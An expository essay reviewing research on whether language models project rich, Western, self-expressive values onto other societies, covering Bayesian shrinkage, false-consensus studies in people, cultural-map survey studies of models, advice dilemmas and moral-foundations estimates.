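Statisticians have a simple formula for combining a starting assumption with evidence. Suppose an interpreter wants to estimate a society's average answer to a question about values:

estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × prior mean

Here "evidence" is the average of the answers the interpreter has seen from that society, and the "prior mean" is what it would have guessed before seeing any. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on three other quantities:

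w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

- n is the number of answers the interpreter has seen.
- σ² is the variance of answers within the society, meaning the average squared distance between one person's answer and the society's mean.
- τ² is the variance the interpreter expects between societies, meaning the squared distance it expects, on average, between a society's true mean and the prior mean.

An interpreter with a small τ² strongly assumes that people are much the same everywhere, so it gives little weight to evidence that they differ. In practice, applying the principle of charity amounts to using one's own answer as the prior mean.

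Take a question with answers from 0 to 10, to which the interpreter's own answer is 8. The true mean is 7 in society A and 2 in society B, and for simplicity the answers it has seen average exactly that. If w is 0.5, its readings are:

A: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.5

B: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5

The societies differ by 5 points, but the interpreter finds a difference of only 2.5. Researchers have also measured this compression in language models. The interpreter is almost right about A, which resembles it, but is off by 3 points on B.

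More evidence reduces the problem. If σ² is 4 and τ² is 1, four answers from each society give w = 1 / (1 + 4/4) = 0.5, as above. With 36 answers, w = 1 / (1 + 4/36) = 0.9, and the reading of B falls to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6. An interpreter more convinced that everyone is alike learns more slowly. If τ² is 0.25, four answers give a weight of only 0.2 and a reading of 6.8 for B, and a weight of 0.9 requires 144 answers.

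Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, found the same pattern with a more elaborate model. In each of 945 simulated pairs, one program estimated how generous the other was from 24 choices the other made about sharing money. When the choices were consistent and the observer's initial beliefs were fairly loose, the final estimates correlated with the truth at about 0.95. When the choices were erratic and the initial beliefs firm, the correlation was about 0.80. The researchers also asked 83 people to predict the choices of computer players. A model that combined prior beliefs with observed choices fitted these predictions much better than models that used either alone, so the formula also roughly describes how people learn about each other.

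It is only an analogy for a language model, which does not count respondents. Here, n loosely represents the amount of relevant text the model has learned from, plus whatever the prompt contains.

### Telling projection from ignorance

An interpreter can compress differences without projecting. Suppose it knows that the world average on the same question is 5 and uses that as its prior mean, which is sensible with so little evidence. With w at 0.5, it estimates A at 6 and B at 3.5. The difference is again 2.5, although the interpreter's own answer of 8 played no part.

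Both methods put B too high. The second reading of B, 3.5, is closer to the truth, but a projecting interpreter with more evidence would get the same result (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5). The direction of the error on A distinguishes the two methods. For any w below 1, projection puts A too high, toward the interpreter's own 8, while relying on the world average puts A too low, toward 5.

Society A helps distinguish the two errors because its true mean lies between the world average and the interpreter's own answer, so the errors shift the estimate in opposite directions. Society B's mean is below both, and a mean of 9 would be above both, so in those cases the errors shift the estimate in the same direction. If the interpreter's own answer were 5, the same as the world average, no society could distinguish the errors. A good test for projection therefore needs questions on which the interpreter's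 answer is unusual, and societies whose means fall between that answer and the average.

Stereotyping produces a different pattern of errors. Suppose the interpreter assumes that A is a thoroughly modern society that would answer 9 and that B is a thoroughly traditional one that would answer 0. With these answers as prior means and w again at 0.5, it reads A as 8 and B as 1, which exaggerates the difference between them. Projection would shift the reading of A in the same direction, so only the error on B distinguishes stereotyping from projection here. A stereotype can also make societies look too similar. An interpreter who assumes that Japan is a country of dutiful children makes it look more like China than it is.

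An interpreter that answers at random will average 5 for every society. One that reads each society correctly half the time and answers at random otherwise will average 6 for A and 3.5 for B, the same as the interpreter that uses the world average. To tell the half-random interpreter from the one that uses the world average, we would have to ask each repeatedly and see how much its answers vary.

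| Interpreter | Reading of A (true mean 7) | Reading of B (true mean 2) | Difference (truly 5) | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects its own answer, 8 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | Errors follow the interpreter's own answer from question to question |
| Falls back on the world average, 5 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | Errors do not depend on the interpreter's own answer |
| Stereotypes A as 9 and B as 0 | 8 | 1 | 7 | Societies with the same image get similar readings |
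| Answers at random half the time | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | Repeated readings of one society vary widely |
| Always answers at random | 5 | 5 | 0 | Readings have no relation to the society |

Real interpreters may do several of these things at once. A language model also has to estimate the world average from its training text. If most of the people who wrote that text would answer 7 or 8, the model may take the world average to be 7.5. It would then read A as 7.25 and B as 4.75, much as if it had projected, even if it never used its own answer. Its own answer probably comes from the same text, so projection and ignorance may be hard to separate in a language model, even in principle.

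### False consensus in people

Psychologists have usually tested for projection differently, by asking people who differ from one another to make estimates about the same group. If people's own answers don't influence their estimates, the estimates should agree on average. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sign that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Forty-eight agreed and 32 refused. Those who agreed estimated on average that 62% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

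The same thing happened in a questionnaire study of 320 students. In one story, a shopper who was secretly filmed praising a supermarket must decide whether to let it use the film in a commercial. Students who would sign the release thought 76% of their peers would sign too, while those who would refuse thought 57% would sign. The effect is relative. Most of the refusers still expected to be in the minority, but they thought refusing was more common than the signers did.

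Ross and colleagues also found that people drew stronger conclusions about the character of those who chose differently from them. Students who refused to wear the sign thought that agreeing revealed more about a person than refusing did, while those who agreed saw little difference. The manager who reads a lack of ambition into the engineer's refusal may be making the same mistake. He has always accepted such moves, so he considers accepting normal and takes her refusal as evidence of her character.

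Later work has mostly confirmed the effect. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári report in *False Consensus Effect* that a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests from 23 studies found a moderate effect. They also describe a 2024 study in which lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites gave estimates of public opinion that reflected their own views. Part of the effect comes from people understanding the options differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found that the effect tends to be larger on items that leave more room for interpretation, as questions about values often do. Someone who takes "obedience to parents" to mean politeness will expect more people to favour it than someone who takes it to mean letting them choose one's husband.

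The American psychologist Robyn Dawes objected to calling the consensus false. In *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999), he compares the students to two people who each draw one chip from a bag of red and blue chips. The one who draws blue should give a higher estimate of the share of blue chips than the one who draws red. If one chip should make no difference to their estimates, neither should the next, and they would learn nothing even from 100,000 chips. A student's own decision about the sign is also a sample of one. If all proportions of blue chips were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the blue share is two thirds after drawing a blue chip and one third after drawing a red one. The students' estimates of 62% and 33% are close to these.

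Dawes gives a small example of the benefit. Three people answer two yes-or-no questions. One says yes only to the first, and the other two say yes only to the second. If they all guess that half the group said yes to each question, their average squared error is 1/36, or about 0.028. If each person instead guesses 5/9 for the question they said yes to and 4/9 for the other, the average falls to 2/81, or about 0.025. Only the two who agree with each other become more accurate, while the person in the minority becomes less accurate.

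Studies of real people support this. Dawes and Mulford (1996), in *The False Consensus Effect and Overconfidence*, found that the more people believed that most others were like them, the more accurately they predicted the others' answers. In data that Dawes describes, Oregon students guessed how most Berkeley students had answered items on a personality questionnaire. Their guesses were quite accurate when they expected the majority to agree with them, but had no accuracy when they expected it to disagree. But he also cites a study in which business students predicted the answers of ordinary consumers. The students' own answers were negatively related to the consumers', so relying on their own answers was a mistake. A language model with WEIRD answers may be in the same position when it interprets the values of most of the world.

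Even people who are typical of a group can rely on themselves too much. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, asked 122 American students whether they agreed with each of 40 personality statements and what percentage of adults would agree. On all 40, those who agreed gave higher average estimates than those who did not. Compared with the real percentages, the students' estimates of agreement were also more inflated for statements they endorsed. Neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the correct figure after each guess reduced it. In another experiment, the bias persisted when participants could see the unanimous answers of 20 randomly chosen people. A participant's own answer should then count for about one part in 21, so the bias can't be sensible use of a small sample.

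People seem to project less onto groups they do not belong to. In earlier research that Krueger and Clement summarize, students relied too heavily on their own answers when judging the general population or their own sex, but not when judging the other sex. *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* (Robbins and Krueger, 2005), a literature review, also found that people project more onto their own groups than onto others. The friend who assumes the engineer chose freely may therefore be more likely to project onto her when thinking of her as a fellow graduate than as the daughter of Chinese parents. We cannot use the human pattern to predict how a language model will behave, because it is unclear whether a model treats any society as its own group.

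Projection does not appear in every study. Stanley and colleagues had 73 students play repeated games in which one player chose between two ways of dividing points with another player. The students took turns choosing and predicting what others would choose. The researchers used the choices to estimate each student's own preferences, such as how much they cared about the other player's points, and the predictions to estimate what each student initially expected of other people. If the students had projected, the two sets of estimates should have been positively correlated. The eight correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.20, and none was statistically significant.

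But the students misjudged one another. On average, they expected other players to mind being behind more than being ahead, while their own choices suggested the opposite. This looks more like a misconception about other people that many of them shared than like projection.

The study could have missed a modest tendency to project. With 73 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.23 to be significant, even before correcting for testing eight correlations. Several of the preferences were also hard to estimate from so few choices, which would weaken any real correlation. The students were predicting how other students would divide points, which is very different from judging what people in another country believe about duty or purity. Researchers have since looked for false consensus in language models, but they can't recognize it without first knowing how a model answers when it isn't asked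 to represent anyone in particular.

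## Whose values the models' own answers resemble

Researchers usually find a model's unprompted profile by giving it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered. They either correlate its answers with each country's average answers or place it on a map of the world's values. By both methods, most models' answers resemble those of people in rich Western countries more than those of people elsewhere. Critics object that the answers depend so much on how researchers ask the questions that they may not measure values at all.

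### Correlating a model with each country

Suppose a survey has three questions with scales from 1 to 10, and a model answers 2, 5 and 9. Country A's average answers are 3, 6 and 9, and country B's are 8, 6 and 3. The model's answers rise where A's rise and where B's fall, so its correlation is close to 1 with A and close to −1 with B. Studies do this with dozens or hundreds of questions and get one correlation per country. The method ignores constant differences, so a model that answered 1, 4 and 8, one point lower on each question, would have the same correlations.

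Atari and colleagues used this method in *Which Humans?*, the founding study in this field. They asked OpenAI's GPT the questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question to roughly match the size of a country's sample. After cleaning the data, they could compare GPT's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables.

The more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled that nation's. Across the 49 nations with a published measure of this cultural distance, the correlation between distance and resemblance was −.70. The researchers also grouped the nations by how similar their answers were overall. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest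 from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

GPT can be closer to Americans than to any other group without being much like them. When Atari and colleagues reduced the 262 variables to a smaller set of underlying dimensions, GPT was an outlier from all the human groups on the third and fourth dimensions.

The study also included a test of thinking style in which people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and say which two belong together. WEIRD people tend to pair hair with beard because both are in the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because one is used on the other. Over 1,100 runs with 20 such triads, GPT's choices were closest, among 31 populations, to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

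In another task, the researchers asked GPT for ten ways "an average person" might complete the sentence "I am…". WEIRD people usually mention personal qualities, such as being athletic or hard-working, while people in many other societies more often mention roles and relatives. GPT produced mostly personal qualities. Unlike the other tasks, this one was about people in general. GPT's average person answered like a WEIRD person, although most people are not WEIRD, and this kind of mistake is hard to tell from projection.

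"WEIRD" may not be the best description of the skew. In Atari and colleagues' data, a country's resemblance to GPT correlated even more strongly with national income per head (.85) than with cultural distance from the United States. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues scored 64 countries and territories separately on each letter of the acronym and compared them with GPT-3.5 on 47 questions. When all five scores were in one regression, wealth was the strongest predictor of resemblance and being Western came second, while education, industry and democracy had no detectable effect of their own. This ranking is tentative, because the five scores overlap a great deal and the effect of being Western was barely statistically significant. GPT-3.5 also resembled East Asian countries and Russia fairly closely, so researchers who use Japan or South Korea as their only non-WEIRD comparison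 will probably underestimate the skew.

### The cultural map

The Inglehart–Welzel map, named after two political scientists, reduces a country's values to two coordinates. It uses ten survey questions, which fall into two groups:

- The horizontal axis runs from survival values to self-expression values. It reflects happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, acceptance of homosexuality, and whether people give priority to security or to having a say.
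- The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. It reflects the importance of God, acceptance of abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence and determination.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, set out the calculation. They first put the countries' average answers to the ten questions on a common scale. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the weighted sum of the ten that captures as much of the variation between countries as possible (PC1), and a second sum, uncorrelated with it, that captures as much as possible of the rest (PC2). Finally they rescale both to match the published map:

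x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Applying the same weights to a model's ten answers places the model on the map too, and its straight-line distance from a country measures how much their values differ. The map shows similarity and does not rank societies. It also shows why "Western" and "American" are not interchangeable. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that the United States is strongly self-expressive but more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies.

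*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five OpenAI models on a map of the values of 107 countries and territories. All five fell nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, the newest, was 0.20 from Finland, 0.21 from Andorra and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. The models leaned toward self-expression by similar amounts but differed more on the secular axis. Tao and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, suggesting the English prompts, the training text and the values of an American development team.

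Each prompt began "You are an average human being" or used a variant such as "typical person" or "world citizen". The resulting profile is therefore partly an estimate of what people in general would say, like GPT's list of "I am…" sentences. That estimate is wrong, because the average human being does not hold Finnish values. Many later studies copied this wording, which makes it hard to separate the values a model expresses from those it attributes to humanity.

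Tao and colleagues then named a country in the prompt, asking each model to answer as an average human being born and living there. This cut the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and people's real answers from 2.42 to 1.57, with the distance shrinking for 71% of countries and territories. It fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland, and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan.

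GPT-4o's default answer was almost perfect for Finland, but it became less accurate when the prompt mentioned the country. Simple projection can't explain this, because a model that read its own values into every country should have done best on Finland. GPT-4o evidently associated Finns with values that differed from its default, and that association was mistaken.

### Models from other developers, and newer ones

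All the models in that study came from OpenAI, which released the last of them in May 2024. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise in 2026 with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were in the self-expression half. Their average position was (2.97, 0.59), only 0.39 from the average of OpenAI's models in the earlier study. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the twelve, leaned the same way but less strongly, at (1.28, 0.39).

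The four Chinese models in this study, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one called Yi, did not consistently resemble China. All four fell on the self-expression side of the map. The two smallest Qwen models were also far more secular than the rest, which is the direction of the Confucian countries, but the largest Qwen model was slightly on the traditional side. The researchers had hoped to learn more from AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, but they could not place it on the map because it refused to answer the question about national pride.

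Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found something similar for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese model. They used 144 questions and data from 66 countries and regions, and asked each model what percentage should go to each answer. They then scored the match with each country by how much of the model's distribution they would have to move, and how far along the scale, to reproduce the country's real answers. A perfect match scores 1. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest for the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and lowest for Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). It did not match China especially well, and its pattern resembled GPT-4's.

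A country with middling opinions will look fairly close to almost any model, so Liu and colleagues also measured how close each country was to the average of all human respondents. Relative to that baseline, DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as closely as expected. It matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia less closely than expected, even though all three had scored well. Some developed countries were closer to the model than to the human average, but most countries, especially developing ones such as Libya, were further from the model, so a tendency to give middling answers does not fully explain the skew.

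Changing the prompt or the language does not remove the skew. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five openly available models to answer the map's ten questions as members of 234 occupations. On average, the models gave more secular answers as accountants and security analysts and more traditional ones as people in religious occupations, but their answers for most occupational fields stayed on the self-expression side of the map, close to Protestant Europe. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) collected a model's moral judgements in several languages and found that they varied with the language but still matched the views of WEIRD countries best.

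### Advice on personal dilemmas

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them to fill in surveys. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading models at the start of 2026. In one, which is close to the engineer's, the eldest child of ageing parents has a great career opportunity abroad, but the younger siblings can't manage alone and the community says the eldest has a duty to stay. Others concern an arranged match, an unhappy marriage and a manager's bad decision. Each ends with the question "What should I do?"

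The prompts were written as if the users came from ten countries. For nine of the countries, each dilemma appeared in three forms: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The American version was in English and named no country. This gave 840 responses. Two other language models scored each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata subtracted from the scores a figure for the country's own values, taken from the World Values Survey.

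On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The difference was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist than the survey figures, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models reflect an outdated image of the Japanese as deferential and group-minded.

These differences are much less informative than they look, because the survey figures often concern something else. Jeripity Venkata describes the survey's questions 45, 71 and 75 as about divorce, authority and gender roles, respectively. According to the World Values Survey catalogue, question 45 asks about greater respect for authority, question 71 about confidence in the government and question 75 about confidence in universities. Six of the ten dilemmas rely on these three questions. The figures do seem to come from the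 questions with those numbers, since Nigerians score as less deferential than Germans on the supposed measure of deference. If so, the 1.85-point gap on whether a wife should give up her career is between the advice and people's confidence in universities.

The advice scores do not depend on the survey, so they are more useful. The table shows them beside the flawed survey figures.

| User's country | Local language, no country named | English, country named | Survey figure |
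|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.78 | 1.94 |
| India | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.08 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 2.55 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 3.85 | 2.73 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.02 | 2.98 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.32 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.77 | 3.33 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.40 | 3.38 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.50 | 4.07 |

The American version scored 4.23. Almost all the other scores are also well above 3, which the scoring instructions define as balanced, and only the advice for India comes close to it. Naming the country usually made the advice more collectivist than using the local language alone. Nigeria's local-language prompts were in English, so they contained no sign of the country. When the user mentioned Nigeria, the score fell by about 0.4.

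The models therefore gave individualist advice by default and partly adjusted it to the user. It is less clear whether they adjusted it enough. No Nigerian or Japanese readers judged the advice, and the two scoring models, which were given the user's country, agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575). Both scoring models may also share the bias they were used to detect.

The Japanese result is still suggestive, because it would fit a stereotype of Japan. Users who said they were from Japan received advice exactly as collectivist as users from China or Mexico did, and more collectivist than users from Nigeria did. But the claim that this advice is too collectivist for Japan rests on the survey figures. Japan has the highest possible score on two of the five questions, the importance of religion and what the catalogue describes as respect for authority, and neither is strong evidence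 of what a Japanese person would tell a friend with an anxious family.

### Differences within countries

A national average hides much disagreement, as the Australian answers on caring for parents showed. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with individual people rather than with national averages. The data on people came from the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which covers 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the study used its most frequent answer.

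For each question, a person's agreement with a model is

1 − (distance between their answers) / (number of possible answers)

If a person answers 1 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, their agreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Wightman and colleagues averaged this score over the questions that every model had answered, then looked for the kinds of people who agreed with the models most.

Country mattered most. Average agreement was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, with a difference of 0.090. But it also varied within the population:

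- Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and religious people in general scored lower than others.
- People who lived comfortably on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it very hard to manage.
- Agreement rose with education, with a further jump between a master's degree and a doctorate.
- People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored about 0.01 below average.

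These differences are small on a scale that runs almost from 0 to 1, but their direction was fairly consistent across models. The models' answers are closer to those of a well-off Swedish Protestant than to those of a poor Bulgarian, and within either country they are closer to those of educated, well-off people.

The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted each country's respondents so that all the countries had roughly the same social make-up. This suggests that Sweden does not score well only because it has more graduates and fewer religious people. For most models, a person's country alone explained between 15% and 22% of the variation in agreement. For every model, country explained at least about as much as 15 social characteristics together, and country and characteristics combined explained far more than either alone.

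How much country explains depends on the questions. For most models, it explained much less on the 21 questions that describe a person's abstract values and ask how similar the respondent is to that person. It explained more when the questions also covered practical and political topics, such as same-sex couples. A study that compares a model only with national averages will therefore miss much of the skew, and how much depends on its questions.

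A high score also doesn't always mean shared values. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement, at 0.745, but it often chose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. Wightman and colleagues calculated what a model that always chose the middle would score, and concluded that choosing the middle could explain part of the pattern but not its core.

### Whether survey answers measure anything in a model

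Several researchers doubt that a language model's answers to a questionnaire reflect attitudes it already had, as we assume a person's answers do.

*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) argues that models answer polls badly but do not favour any social group. It reports that models have a strong bias on each topic and vary their answers too little, and that the direction of the bias changes randomly from topic to topic. On this view, a model's answers might resemble a Swede's on religion and a Nigerian's on work, and researchers who tested only a few topics could mistake these chance resemblances for a worldview.

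This may well be true of many individual answers. GPT was also an outlier on two dimensions, which fits the idea that models have quirks no human group shares. But purely random biases would not explain why resemblance to GPT declined so steadily with cultural distance across 262 variables, or why ten models from different developers all fell on the same side of the map. Those models learned from overlapping text, so their results are not independent, but whatever they share pushes them in one direction. Models can have random quirks on single topics and also a lean that shows up only over many topics.

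Another objection concerns multiple-choice questions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models 25 questions from an American census survey and measured the probability each model assigned to "A", "B" and so on. The models strongly favoured certain letters, often "A", regardless of which answer the letter labelled. When the researchers shuffled the options and averaged the results, this preference cancelled out, and the models' responses were split almost evenly between all the answers.

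This can create a false resemblance. Suppose 55% of one group and 90% of another say yes to a question. A model that picks yes or no with equal probability, regardless of the question, will look much more like the first group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained much of the apparent bias towards particular groups in earlier studies. Models seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly divided opinions.

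The objection is strongest against small models and against studies that rely on letter probabilities. The census questions were also about facts such as a person's sex, income and health insurance, which don't apply to a model, although the researchers found the same pattern in other surveys. The objection is weaker against the map. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, four models, including GPT-4o, rated the acceptability of homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time, rather than splitting their answers evenly.

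Their study raises a different problem, which is that positions on the map are unstable. They wrote the instructions in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, without changing the questions. This alone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units, about as far as the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question on homosexuality one way under the first wording and differently under 25 of the other 29. Nguyen and Ahmad summarize such instability for each model and question as a ratio:

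noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over wordings) / spread between models

A value above 1 means that a model's answer varies more with chance and wording than the models differ from one another. This happened in 49 of 117 cases. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two, so larger models are not always more consistent.

The ratio's denominator is the spread between models. If every model gave nearly the same strongly Western answer, that spread would be tiny and the ratio could be very high, even though the lean would be obvious. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to distrust the claim that one model is more Finnish and another more Dutch, but not the claim that both are far from Jordan.

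Refusals cause more trouble because they are not random. Llama 3.1 refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings. In the European study, refusals ranged from under 1% of answers for one model to about 21% for Claude Opus 4.7. Developers are most likely to train models to avoid questions on contested moral topics, but these questions are among those that best distinguish societies, so a researcher who drops them loses some of the best evidence.

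Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, shows that how a model's answers are collected also affects which countries it appears to resemble. He gave 143 survey questions to four small open models, had them either answer with a bare number or reason first, and either took the most probable output or sampled several. To compare a model with a country, he put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences. When Mistral reasoned first, its difference from the United States was 0.022 with sampled answers, similar to that between two Western countries. With only the most probable output, the difference was 0.188, well over twice that between Germany and Iran (0.069).

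Libovický also tested whether the models' answers to different questions are related in the way people's are. People who want religion to have a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated how the answers to each pair of questions varied together, across people in each country and across repeated runs of each model. Mistral came closest to American averages with the same settings that had given 0.022. But its pattern of links between answers was further from the American pattern (1.62) than any two countries' patterns were from each other (0.64 to 0.95).

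This is good evidence that repeated runs of a model can't stand in for a population, but weaker evidence that the model has no lean of its own. If we interviewed one Dutch woman a hundred times, her answers would not vary together as those of a hundred Dutch people do, but that wouldn't mean she had no values. The models Libovický tested are also much smaller than the ones most people use.

The best way to address doubts about surveys is to test models without one. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the map's ten questions with scenarios and converts the probability a model gives to each choice into coordinates. The dilemma study has models write open-ended advice. As scored by other models, this advice leans individualist, as the surveys would suggest. On one dilemma, though, the models tended to tell employees to defer to a manager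 who was making a mistake.

In an earlier open-ended test, *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) had an older OpenAI model play people of various ages and nationalities in an interview about God, children, abortion and the nation. Another program then judged which survey statements the answers supported. The answers were too traditional for most groups, and the errors were largest for highly secular countries such as Japan and the Czech Republic. The model also made older people more traditional than younger ones, although the survey showed a slight tendency the other way. These results are compatible with the lean toward self-expression, which lies on the map's other axis. Because each interviewee had a nationality, the errors reflect the model's idea of other people more than its own default.

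Models' default answers lean toward the values of rich, secular or self-expressive societies, and toward those of educated and comfortable people within them. This fairly general finding holds across two large surveys, several ways of asking and developers on three continents, but the exact coordinates and most rankings of which country a model resembles most are not reliable. The evidence also does not show that a model has a system of values in the way a person does. None of these studies includes the models that the leading companies released in the autumn of 2026, so it is unknown whether the lean has weakened since.

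A test for projection has to compare answers question by question, because a model's map position is too coarse a measure. Two models can share a position and still disagree on half the questions, and a change of tone can move either model a distance that spans several countries on the map.

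## How well models estimate the moral values of other societies

Two large studies from 2026 compared models' estimates for different countries with survey results, one on moral foundations and the other on everyday manners. The models made societies look more alike than they are in the manners study, and probably in the moral foundations study too. Taken alone, that result could come from projection, ignorance or some kinds of stereotyping.

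### Moral foundations in 48 countries

Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari published *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* in March 2026. They asked whether language models misjudge whole nations as systematically as American liberals and conservatives misjudge each other, which Graham had measured in earlier work. Atari had previously led *Which Humans?*.

*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that compared language models' estimates of moral values with answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries to a questionnaire on the six moral foundations. The researchers reweighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer each question, ten times per question, which produced 103,680 estimates.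 They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

The GPT models tended to overestimate the overall moral concern of Americans, Canadians and Australians, and to underestimate that of Nigerians, Moroccans and Indonesians. Zewail told UMass Amherst (2026) that the models portray less WEIRD nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are". Dolan reports that the models overestimated the moral foundations of care and authority in Western nations, and underestimated equality and purity in most nations, especially less Westernized ones.

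To measure how far off a country's whole profile was, the researchers used the straight-line distance between the estimated and the surveyed scores:

d = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e₆²)

Each e is the error on one foundation. A model would be 1.22 away whether it was 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low on all six, so the distance measures the size of an error but not its direction. The distance was largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, also single out the Middle East. Atari told Dolan that models may estimate values more accurately in countries with a freer press, such as Sweden and the Netherlands. That would make sense if the models learned from less text, or less candid text, about other countries.

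The researchers also surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language. They translated the survey into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of the non-Western populations. The researchers found the same pattern when they used a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, with data from 63 countries in 29 languages. This theory divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, including helping family, returning favours and being brave. The English prompts and the choice of moral foundations therefore can't fully explain the underestimates.

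The people in the main survey answered online, so they may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. The models' errors are therefore probably larger than the study found. For example, if Moroccans who don't answer online surveys care more about purity than those who do, the models underestimate Moroccans' concern for purity by even more than the results show.

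The way people use rating scales is a more serious problem. Agreeing with any statement in the MFQ-2 raises the score, so people who readily agree with statements of any kind will look morally concerned about everything. In an earlier survey of 19 nations with the MFQ-2, people in the United Arab Emirates who scored high on equality also tended to score high on proportionality (a correlation of .47), although the two are rival principles for dividing rewards. In Belgium the correlation was close to zero. Emiratis may sincerely hold both principles, or they may be more willing to agree with statements in general. If they are more willing to agree, the models' errors partly reflect how people answer questionnaires rather than what they value.

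### Whether the errors shrink, reverse or exaggerate the real differences

The effect of these errors depends on which societies actually score higher. The table gives averages on the 1-to-5 scale from the same survey of 19 nations. The survey did not include the United States, Canada or Australia, so New Zealand is the nearest substitute.

| Country | Care | Equality | Authority | Purity | Average of all six |
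|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.18 | 4.19 | 4.18 |
| Morocco | 4.21 | 3.36 | 3.95 | 3.93 | 3.97 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.21 | 3.80 | 3.91 |
| Switzerland | 3.95 | 3.27 | 3.52 | 2.95 | 3.52 |
| New Zealand | 3.84 | 2.61 | 3.48 | 2.58 | 3.22 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 2.73 |

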